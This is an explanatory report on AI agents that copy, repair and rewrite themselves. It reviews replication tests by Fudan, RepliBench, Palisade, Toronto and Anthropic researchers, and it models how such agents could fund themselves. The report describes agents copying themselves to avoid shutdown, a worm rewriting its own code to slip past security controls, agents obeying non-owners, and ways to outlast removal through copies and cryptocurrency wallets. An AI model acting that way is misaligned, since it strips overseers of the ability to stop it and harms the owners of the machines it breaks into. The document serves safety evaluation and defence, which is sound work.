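# AI agents that copy, repair and rewrite themselves: identity, safety and responsibility

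## What an agent is made of, and what it can copy or change

An AI agent is a computer system in which software runs a large language model in a loop, so that the model can use tools and act over many steps. Examples include a travel assistant that searches for flights, compares prices and books a seat, and a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests until they pass. Some agents also keep records from one session to the next, hold money or rent computing power, restart after a failure, edit their own instructions, or start copies of themselves. These abilities make it harder to tell whether a running agent is still the one that someone approved, whether its safety rules still hold, and who is responsible for harm it causes. The answers depend largely on what the agent physically consists of, because its parts sit in different places and different people control them.

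### The parts and who controls them

A language model alone keeps nothing between requests. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls it a stateless inference engine, which takes in a prompt and returns a response. The surrounding software, known as the harness or scaffolding, turns that into continuing activity. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes simple agents in which the harness sent the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model generated text naming its next action. The harness carried out that action on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), added the action and its outcome to the prompt, and sent the longer prompt back. That prompt was the model's only record of its earlier steps.

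Present-day agents have more parts than this. OpenClaw, a free personal-assistant harness that drew intense interest from late January 2026, is a useful example because several research groups have described its workings in detail. The table's figures for weights, harness and text files follow the estimates in *Personality self-replicators*, an early 2026 essay on the risk of such agents spreading. The storage figure for the host comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks in February 2026.

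| Part | What it is | Who normally controls it | Rough size | Changing or copying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | The developer, if the model is hosted; anyone who downloads them, if it is open-weight | 1 TB for 500 billion numbers; 18 GB for 9 billion | Change takes further training; copying takes storage and, for a closed model, theft |
| Harness | Software that feeds the model context, runs its tools and stores its state | The person who installs it | About 8,000 files for OpenClaw | Anyone can edit it or download it afresh |
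| Identity files | Short texts that give the agent's role, manner and rules | The owner, and often the agent too | About 50 KB | A text edit; a copy takes moments |
| Persistent memory | Notes and logs from earlier sessions | The agent writes it; the owner can read and edit it | Up to about 1 MB | As easy as the identity files |
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys and tokens | The owner supplies them; the issuing service can cancel them | A few lines of text | Easy to copy if readable; only the issuer can renew them |
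| Host machine | The computer that runs the harness | The owner or a hosting company | 20 GB of storage per agent in the laboratory study | No copying; a new instance needs another machine or a share of this one |

The parts of an OpenClaw agent can be stored in different places. Its main identity file is on the user's disk or virtual machine, as noted in *Autoreflection* (2026), while the model's weights are either downloaded locally or accessed through a paid service. The harness accepts any language model, so an owner can replace the model without changing the rest of the agent. Shapira and colleagues used Claude Opus, which Anthropic hosts without releasing the weights, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public.

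The identity files are a small part of an agent but govern much of its behaviour. According to the appendix of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one file holds operating instructions, another the persona, tone and behavioural boundaries, and a third the agent's name and self-description. The harness inserts them into the model's context on every turn, cutting each off at 20,000 characters by default. Anyone who can edit these files can change the agent, and the agent can commonly edit them itself. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), OpenClaw's central design idea is that the agent updates its persistent files as it learns, and the owner edits them or installs new skills.

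Whether an agent can rewrite its own character depends partly on file permissions, which an operator can restrict. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen OpenClaw agents, none of which had write access to its own persona file, a restriction meant to prevent personality drift. *SemaClaw* (2026) builds a similar restriction into the harness. Its persona stays fixed for the life of an instance (one running process of an agent), while its workspace can change from task to task.

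Memory works in much the same way. OpenClaw keeps a file of lasting facts and preferences, adds a log for each day, and provides a search tool over both. Anything not written to a file is lost to the agent. Ash, one of the laboratory agents, spent part of a night discussing a broken mailbox with a researcher in a group channel. The next morning, in a private channel, Ash had no record of the conversation until the researcher pasted in the transcript. An owner can also move the files to a different model, although *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cautions that the new model may use the same information differently.

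Credentials give an agent access to outside services. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw stores them as unencrypted text in the user's home directory, so an agent that can read its own folder can generally read its own keys. The owner or the issuing service can still cancel a key, which is one of the easier ways to stop an agent. Some designs remove part of this control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside a protected area of a processor, where not even the deployer can extract them.

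### Memory, resources, repair, copying and self-modification

Each of the abilities at issue has a harmless form that operators authorise every day.

Persistent memory means records that an agent keeps between sessions and consults later. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages because nobody had specified when to stop. To fix this, they first had it track its earlier replies.

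Resource acquisition means obtaining money, accounts or computing power for the agent's own operation. A web shop that automatically rents extra servers during a sale, up to a spending limit, does this in a small way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "resource autonomy" for acquiring and spending enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. The shop's software doesn't meet that definition, because it spends its owner's money and stops when the owner stops paying.

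Self-repair means that an agent restores itself to a working or earlier state after damage, failure or termination. A familiar example is a service that restarts after a crash. Foster's more elaborate example is an operator in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. The operator compares the observed state of a cluster with the desired one and applies corrections that a human developer specified in advance. An agent built on a language model can work out what to do during the repair, so it may take steps that nobody listed or reviewed.

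Copying means starting a new instance from an agent's weights, files or memory that can run on its own. Duplicating a file without running it only makes a backup. *Personality self-replicators* gives a deliberately mundane example. Alice creates an agent named BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a cloud hosting service. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, transfers its identity files and starts the second instance. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades copying by distance, from duplicating a file in the working folder, to launching a new process, to copying into a neighbouring container, to reaching a remote machine.

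Self-modification covers an agent's changes to its own identity files, memory, tools, code or weights. If an owner asks for shorter answers and the agent adds a line to its operating instructions, it has modified itself with permission. It is less clear whether an agent has modified itself when it writes a script and uses it at once. Xie (2026) observes in *Dalek* that the file system, the loading software or a human operator determines whether the script survives a restart, passes to a copy, or counts as part of the agent. The same script may be discarded after a task on one installation and become a permanent new ability on another. To know what an agent has become, a reviewer needs to examine those arrangements as well as what the agent wrote.

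### Copying the weights or copying the files

BobClaw's copy calls the same hosted model as the original rather than containing its own, and its harness came from a public repository. This is file replication, in which only the identity files and memory move. In the discussion under *Personality self-replicators*, its author wrote that people had often wrongly assumed that a self-copying agent must take the model along. In weight replication, the agent does have to move or download the model and then run it on another machine.

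On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, a megabyte of text takes about a second to upload, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days. The receiving end would also need hardware able to run the weights. An agent that copies only its files depends instead on a model provider, which can refuse its requests, but the agent can switch to another provider.

An agent running on an open-weight model can replicate its weights without stealing them, by downloading another copy from a public site. Kinniment and colleagues wanted their threshold for dangerous autonomy to be useful even after a model had leaked, so they left out the ability to steal weights. Small models also make replication easier, and Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimated in October that such models might be months away from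 copying themselves across cheap household devices. As open-weight models improve, the two kinds of replication will increasingly overlap, because an agent that can run its own model no longer needs a provider's permission.

Neither kind is dangerous merely because a copy exists. Alice ordered hers. If BobClaw's copy had gone on to start a third instance, nobody would have ordered that one, though every technical step could have been identical. A request from a human doesn't always mean that an operator ordered the copy. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who has administrative authority over it, from non-owners, who only talk to it, and their agents sometimes obeyed non-owners. If a stranger talks an agent into making a copy, no operator has ordered it. Orders can also become outdated, and the essay counts a human who has stopped paying attention as a case of lapsed control.

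This makes unauthorised copying hard to detect from outside. A commenter on the essay noted that the likely signs of such copying, such as new servers and outbound file transfers, also appear in legitimate deployment. The difference is that legitimate deployment has a record of who gave permission, for how many copies and for how long.

### From von Neumann to the first tests

The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than the internet. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann described one with three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, places the duplicate description in the new machine and starts it. As Xie explains, the description never has to contain a description of itself, because the machine uses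 it once as instructions and once as plain data. An agent's identity files are also used in both ways, since the harness loads them as instructions and a copying command treats them as inert text. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the research firm BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson soon made a version that copied itself. At Xerox, John Shoch and Jon Hupp built useful, authorised worms, which they described in *The “worm” programs* (1982). Each worm ran in segments on several machines, and when it needed more, a maintenance mechanism found idle computers and replicated the program there. The worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988 was unauthorised, and it led to the first felony conviction under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues at the non-profit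 METR tested language-model agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install their weights and scaffolding on new machines, improve themselves, and change approach when a strategy failed. The twelve test tasks included writing a script to restart an agent whenever its virtual machine restarted. The agents tested completed only the easiest tasks.

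### Why the combination matters

Foster concedes that long-running services persist, that background programs act unprompted, and that planning software has pursued objectives for decades. He says what is new is that one general-purpose system does all three. For oversight, it matters more in practice that each added capability can disable a particular way of stopping the agent.

Qu and colleagues describe in stages how an agent becomes harder to stop. An agent whose sponsor pays for everything stops when the sponsor ends the process or cancels its credentials. One that earns its own running costs can survive the loss of its sponsor, but still stops if the hosting company shuts down its machine. Once it can also start copies elsewhere, shutting down one machine leaves the others running, so stopping the agent means stopping its whole lineage, which includes its copies and their copies. Self-modification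 then lets the lineage change tactics when a platform blocks it. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that safety evaluators who can no longer assume a single supervised instance have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time.

Nobody has shown an agent completing the whole progression and sustaining itself for long outside the laboratory. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still found little evidence of agents supporting themselves economically for long periods. The February laboratory agents rarely scheduled work on their own initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and Ash could not register an email account without help. Capabilities have advanced quickly since, so these observations are a poor guide to the limits of what agents can do. They do suggest that agents will gain these abilities unevenly, with memory and file copying well ahead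 of economic self-support.

However, partial combinations already cause trouble. Suppose a malicious web page gets an agent to add a harmful line to its identity file. The harness loads this file at every start, so the line takes effect each time. If the agent copied itself that evening, the copy has the line too. An owner who finds and deletes the line in the original the next morning has repaired only one of the two agents. An automatic restore from the previous night's backup would then put the line back in the original.

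## How an agent copies itself, and how well it does so in tests

To copy itself, an agent must obtain a machine, place its weights or files there, start the copy, and check that the copy runs and could make another. Researchers have tested these four steps since late 2024, and in that time agents have gone from duplicating a model inside one computer to spreading through a network of 33 machines. Almost all of the tests measure how often an agent succeeds when researchers tell it to copy itself or give it a goal that copying would serve. There is much less evidence on how inclined agents are to copy themselves unasked.

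### The four stages

BobClaw, the agent in the earlier example, rented its server through its owner's account. An agent without such an account would have to open one and pay for it, or break into someone else's computer. In most of the tests, the researchers either gave the agent a machine or planted weaknesses that let it break into one, so the results provide little evidence of how well agents rent computers on their own.

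To place a copy on a new machine, an agent mostly has to move data. It can send everything itself, or it can have the new machine download the harness and any open weights from public sites, so that only the identity files and memory have to come from the original.

Starting a copy is harder when the copy runs its own model. The agent has to install inference software, which loads the weights into memory and generates text from them. That software has to suit the processor, memory and operating system of a machine the agent has never used. A copy that calls a hosted model needs only the harness and a valid access key.

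The final check matters because a copy can start but be unable to reach its model, use its tools or find another machine, in which case it can't make further copies. As with an infection, the number of copies keeps growing only if each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. An agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts therefore needs to average more than three attempts before it is removed.

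Where agents fail depends on the model and on how they get the machine. For small models, the main obstacle is starting the copy. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic惊人预警*, a Chinese news report on Zhou and Freeman's experiments, divides the process into finding a target, gaining permission to run programs on it, setting up inference and spreading further. It describes setting up inference as the difficult part. Zhou and Freeman found that models with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could already do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. A stronger model, or a harness that does more of the work, can overcome this, and most of the remaining failures come earlier, when the agent tries to get control of a machine.

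### Moving files or moving weights

File replication avoids most of the work of placing and starting a copy. The table compares the identity files of an OpenClaw agent with the weights of models of three sizes used in the tests below. It assumes two bytes per parameter and a connection that always runs at full speed.

| What moves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
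|---|---|---|---|
| Identity files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Weights, 9 billion parameters | 18 GB | 4 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Weights, 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 12 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weights, 122 billion parameters | 244 GB | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |

The weights of the 27-billion-parameter model are about a million times larger than the identity files. Compression can shrink the weights to around a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, but they are still several hundred thousand times larger. A model of that size also normally needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), whereas a copy made from files can run on any ordinary server that can hold the harness, because the provider's computers run the model.

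But the copy depends on the provider, which can inspect, slow or refuse its requests, or cancel the access key. If all the copies use their original owner's key, cancelling it stops them all. Separate keys would prevent this, but each would need an account and a way to pay for it.

A copy that carries its own model escapes these controls. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying agent around an open-weight model and point out that service refusals and rate limits don't affect it. Their agent also combined the two kinds of copying. When it captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. Machines without one received only the agent software and sent their requests to the captured GPUs. These smaller copies were as easy to make as copies of ordinary files, and they didn't depend on an outside provider that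 could cut them off.

Researchers have mostly studied whether agents can copy their model weights, although copying an agent's files is easier. Renting a server, installing a public program and transferring a small folder are routine jobs for a coding agent. Low success rates in the weight-copying tests are therefore no evidence that an agent would struggle to copy its files.

### Early tests, in which researchers supplied the machine

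In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed what they called the self-replicating red line. They had built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The Llama agent produced a live, separate copy of itself in half of its trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. The researchers ran few trials, and they removed the most difficult stage by starting the agent on a computer that already held its weights. The agent had to copy the weights to another place in the file system and start them, which took roughly thirty steps of ordinary command-line work. The agents recovered from errors on the way, but they didn't have to earn money, obtain a machine or survive on it, so they fell short of the standard for autonomous replication that Kinniment and colleagues had proposed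 a year earlier.

The Fudan group's second study, from March 2025, covered many more systems. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of the 32 models Pan's group tested replicated themselves, and that the group found the ability even in models of about 14 billion parameters, which can run on a good personal computer. The study is unusual because some prompts told the model to do things like "prevent yourself from being killed" without saying how, so a model that copied itself had chosen that way of carrying out the instruction. This gives a little evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves, though a prompt that mentions being killed strongly suggests copying.

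In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests in which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke replication into its component skills. The institute wanted early warning because an agent that spreads by itself might be anything from an annoyance, like a persistent spam bot, to a source of costly cyberattacks, and its spread might be hard to reverse. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of where they are stored, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving fast.

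In RepliBench, models could start servers with cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out past simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that companies impose on new customers and with setting up copies that would keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Separate component scores also overstate how well a model would do at the whole job. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent stages 90% of the time gets through all four only 66% of the time.

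### Tests in which the agent had to break in

By May 2026 agents could carry out the whole sequence against computers that researchers had made vulnerable. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave agents a target machine running a web application with one of four kinds of planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain credentials, and leave behind a working model and a copy of its own harness and prompt. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the flaw. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model less than a quarter of the size, reached 33% while running on a single A100, a common data-centre GPU. The smaller model's better result is more worrying than the percentage alone suggests, because a smaller model is easier to copy and cheaper to run.

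Palisade's highest figure, 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is the share of attempts in which Opus copied another model's weights. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run on their developers' servers, so agents that use them have no access to the weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Palisade therefore had these agents install and run Qwen's weights on the target, as a stand-in for their own. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. The agent that Opus created was a Qwen model in a copied harness, with Qwen's abilities. If it ran Qwen3.6-27B and succeeded a third of the time, the chance of getting from Opus to a second generation with one attempt at each step would be about 27%.

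The 81% success rate is still strong evidence of the installing model's skill. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded about 5% of the time in the same test, so the rate rose sixteenfold in roughly a year. Developers have since released stronger models. Palisade also confirmed that a successful replica could attack a new target and produce further copies with no human involved.

Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested in June 2026 how far such a chain could go. They released their agent, which they call an AI-driven worm, on one machine in an isolated imitation of a company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated smart devices, and the agent had no advance information about its layout or weaknesses. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each for seven days without human help. The worm used an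 unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The model first ran on GPU machines outside the network, which represented machines captured at an earlier stage, and gradually moved to machines the worm had captured inside.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines, and started working copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the 33-machine network. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this is 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70%.) The longest lines of descent reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. The worm failed most often at breaking in. In an average run, it failed to take control of about eight machines after spotting a weakness, but it started working copies on about 88% of the machines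 it controlled, failing on fewer than three.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the overall success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm reached more of the network than that because its copies kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, three attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same machine aren't independent, since whatever defeated one may defeat the next, but the calculation shows why a group of copies that keeps trying can succeed more often than a single attempt would. The copies also divided the targets among themselves and shared what they had learned.

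Earlier evaluators had judged models of this size too weak for the job because they lost track of long tasks, repeated failed attempts and wrote faulty code. Guan and colleagues compensated with an elaborate harness, software that split the work into eight phases, three of them devoted to replication, checked that each phase had succeeded before allowing the next, and supplied ready-made tools for operations that small models tend to get wrong. The worm's results therefore show what a modest model can do after skilled people have built software around it. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to build a similar harness, and Guan and colleagues have withheld the details that would help.

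### Copying onto cheap devices

An 80 GB GPU is expensive, and its owner will probably notice if someone else is using it. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a self-copying agent could do without one. They tested the parts of this question in separate experiments, so it is easy to attribute one experiment's result to another.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware, including a small hobbyist computer, a Mac and a gaming graphics card. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time and some later generations reached 84%. The weights stayed the same, and all the improvement came from a short text that each generation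 passed on. According to the Chinese report, letting the small model ask a much stronger one for advice helped less, because the small model often failed to identify what to ask.

Another experiment tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. The researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a few layers and passed the result to the next. The chain produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so writing 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of infected devices would double only every few days.

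The copying took place on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers placed a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two concessions the researchers made. The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so that model ran on a separate server.

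Zhou and Freeman combine these results with a trend in model improvement to forecast that small replicators may be months away. They assume that replication requires GLM-5.2's level of ability and estimate when a model small enough for cheap devices will reach it. According to the Chinese report, they assumed an improvement of 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. At that rate, a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate. It also relies on the index to measure the skill that small models lack, but a model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at completing the whole sequence without a mistake.

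### What the critics say, and what the later tests answer

Security specialists most often object that researchers planted the weaknesses in the test machines. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes one making this point about Palisade's study. He added that malware has copied itself for decades, although nobody has seen malware in the wild that does it with a locally running language model. The objection applies equally to Palisade's public simulator of how agents might spread across the real internet, because it starts from their success rates on deliberately vulnerable machines.

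In the Toronto experiment, Guan and colleagues chose flaws and misconfigurations that are common in real company networks, and the agent had to work out which one each machine had. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings, so it wasn't simply repeating attacks from its training data. But every machine in the test network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this density is artificial and that they didn't test whether the agent could find scattered targets or avoid detection. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the agent would have to examine about ten times as many to make the same number of copies, and each examination might alert a defender. The researchers did make the test harder than necessary in one respect, by counting a machine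 as compromised only when the agent had administrator control, which replication doesn't strictly require.

Zhou and Freeman's experiment didn't test this, because their worm never had to break in. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, complained that the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline", as Nolan quotes him. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the targets had no login. He is right that the experiment shows nothing about hacking, but how much that matters depends on how easy the target devices are to break into. Conventional malware already gets into cheap devices in large numbers. For example, the Chinese report mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that infected more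 than two million machines. A self-copying agent could use the same openings without being better at breaking in than existing malware.

Critics of Palisade's study also doubted that large models could move around unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts point to the network traffic that copying weights would create and the computing resources each copy would need. A transfer of 244 GB to a machine that normally handles email should stand out. The later experiments reduce the amount of data. The Toronto worm installed its model only on machines with a suitable GPU, and in the TV-box arrangement no device would need to receive more than about 3.5 GB of a 26-billion-parameter model. A download from a popular public site may also look like ordinary use. But nobody was watching for suspicious traffic in either experiment, so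 it is still untested whether a real defender would notice.

The objection about hardware also has a partial answer. The Toronto worm ran its own model on captured machines, but those machines had expensive GPUs. The TV boxes ran a model without copying anything. GLM-5.2 did the copying, but it is far too large for a TV box. No experiment has yet had a small model run on cheap devices, direct its own spread from them and break into the next ones. Kurtzer's complaint is therefore fair if readers take the headline to mean that small models can already do this. Zhou and Freeman themselves claim that such models may be able to within months. The wide gap between GLM-5.2 and the smaller models in their test supports both the view that small models can't do this yet and the warning that they may soon. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick read the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

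The large 2026 experiments provide little evidence about whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. Palisade's prompt told its agents to replicate, and The Decoder notes that the test measures the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity. Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread as widely as possible, and Zhou and Freeman gave theirs the task of copying itself. A high score under such instructions shows that the agent can follow them, so the 81% score is not the likelihood that Claude would try to escape.

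The closest evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves comes from prompts that give a goal and leave the method open. WIRED reports that in several recent experiments by Pan, models with a little prompting broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves there to get more resources. Futurism describes a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when told that it faced shutdown. These cases show that models can choose copying as a means to another goal. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, where the prompts don't mention threats and the tasks rarely call for a second machine. The Toronto worm was told to spread but not to improve itself, yet it sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls inside the test environment. This led the researchers to adopt the rule that containment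 must sit outside the machines the agent runs on, where it can't reach.

Whether an agent is inclined to copy itself matters less if a person orders it to. Several of the experts in Live Science's report consider criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking a more immediate danger than an agent that gets out of control on its own. This is a good reason to doubt stories of spontaneous escape, but it weakens the complaint that researchers told their agents to copy themselves, because a criminal would give the same instruction. The tests with explicit instructions imitate that case fairly well, except that the researchers planted weaknesses and included no defenders.

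Such a criminal could tailor attacks to many targets cheaply, because the agent reasons about each machine and runs on computing power that its victims pay for. Guan and colleagues observe that tailoring an attack used to take expert time, which led attackers to concentrate on valuable victims, while ordinary worms spread cheaply but could exploit only the flaws their makers had programmed them to use. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who didn't take part in the study, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Those countermeasures would have to deal with the copies as well as the criminal, because the worm needed no human after its launch and would have kept spreading even if the person who started it had been arrested.

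## How an agent could pay for itself and outlast attempts to remove it

The Toronto worm needed no income because it ran on computers it had broken into. An agent that doesn't steal computing power can run only while it or someone else pays for that power. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues set out what an agent would need to pay for itself and survive attempts to shut it down. They call such a system a "self-sovereign agent" and argue that it is possible in the near term. Their model has two conditions, one about money and one about the speed of copying, and both are simple enough to test with numbers.

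### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means that it works without a human overseeing it in real time. Resource autonomy means that it can fund itself. Persistence means that it can move, copy or restart itself on different companies' computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change. The definition doesn't require consciousness, or even goals of the agent's own. They assume that the agent keeps pursuing an objective its developer chose, such as steady revenue, and changes only its methods.

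An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The model arranges them in the four-level progression outlined earlier.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks while a sponsor pays | End the process or cancel its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money and covers its own costs | Shut down its machine or hosting account |
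| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | As at level 3, but the copies change tactics in response |

Real agents need not climb these levels in order. The Toronto worm had the copying of level 3 without the income of level 2.

Banks check who their customers are, which is a problem for an agent with no legal identity. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-sovereign agents to use cryptocurrency wallets. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and no company can close the wallet itself. Some services that sell access to language models and a few cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency.

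Once an agent has copies, the developer has to decide who keeps the money the copies earn. In the simplest arrangement, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything, which leaves the developer with neither profit nor control. Alternatively, all the copies can share one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can then take the profits, and can stop the copies by withdrawing the funds. A third, "dual-wallet" design works like a tax. Each copy pays its running costs from a private wallet, and when the balance passes a threshold, it sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. With a threshold of $100 and a rate of 50%, a copy holding $140 would send $20.

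Qu and colleagues expect the shared-wallet and dual-wallet designs to appear first, because developers can make money from them. The dual-wallet design is more troubling because emptying the shared wallet wouldn't stop the copies, which would still have their private funds.

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when it satisfies this condition over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

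Inference is the cost of running the model. Tool costs are charges for using outside services, cloud costs cover servers and storage, and transaction costs are payment fees. Retry costs are the money the agent spends on failed attempts.

Two figures in the paper allow a rough test of whether an agent could pay for itself. The builder of one agent wrote on LinkedIn that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $28.60 a day. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. The remaining $4.60 or so a day has to cover the other four costs. If the agent had to redo a fifth of its work, the extra inference would cost $4.80 a day, which is more than what remains.

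The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any real agent broke even. An agent that finished its posts in eight hours and then shut down would pay only $8 for inference. But one good week is weak evidence of a steady income, and a hundred copies each publishing 2,000 posts a week would compete for the same readers and advertisers.

### How well agents earn money now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether agents can do work that people have paid for. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork and include animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant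 Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's result, reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

The projects' prices give a rough idea of what these scores might be worth. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average price at about $630 and the median at $200. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8%, an agent working on average-priced projects would earn about $100 per attempt on average, which is less than that limit. At 41.3% it would earn about $260 and could make a profit, but on a $200 project at the same rate it would earn only $83. These estimates assume that Fable 5.2 would need to spend as much as Fable 5 and that a project's price doesn't affect the chance of success. An agent that chose only the jobs it was good at would do better.

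But the index tests agents only after somebody has found the client and agreed what to make, which may be the hardest part of freelancing for an agent. Scale Labs excluded projects that needed direct contact with clients. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that tasks like those in the index are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that an agent could do a whole job. Later results support them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

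An experiment that began on 30 November 2026 for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* included the parts of business that the index leaves out. Three leading models each devised and started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the setup. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. After 77 hours, the businesses had made 12 sales worth $825.91, and all 15 had lost money, for a total loss of $2,742.

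GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little, but it sold nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and programmes for funerals. It took in $698 but spent about $1,711, so it earned back 41 cents of each dollar it spent. Every sale came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable's sales would have been about $1,640, only about $70 less than it spent. This is a good reason to take seriously Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to profitability. The break-even condition should also include advertising, which is missing from its list of costs.

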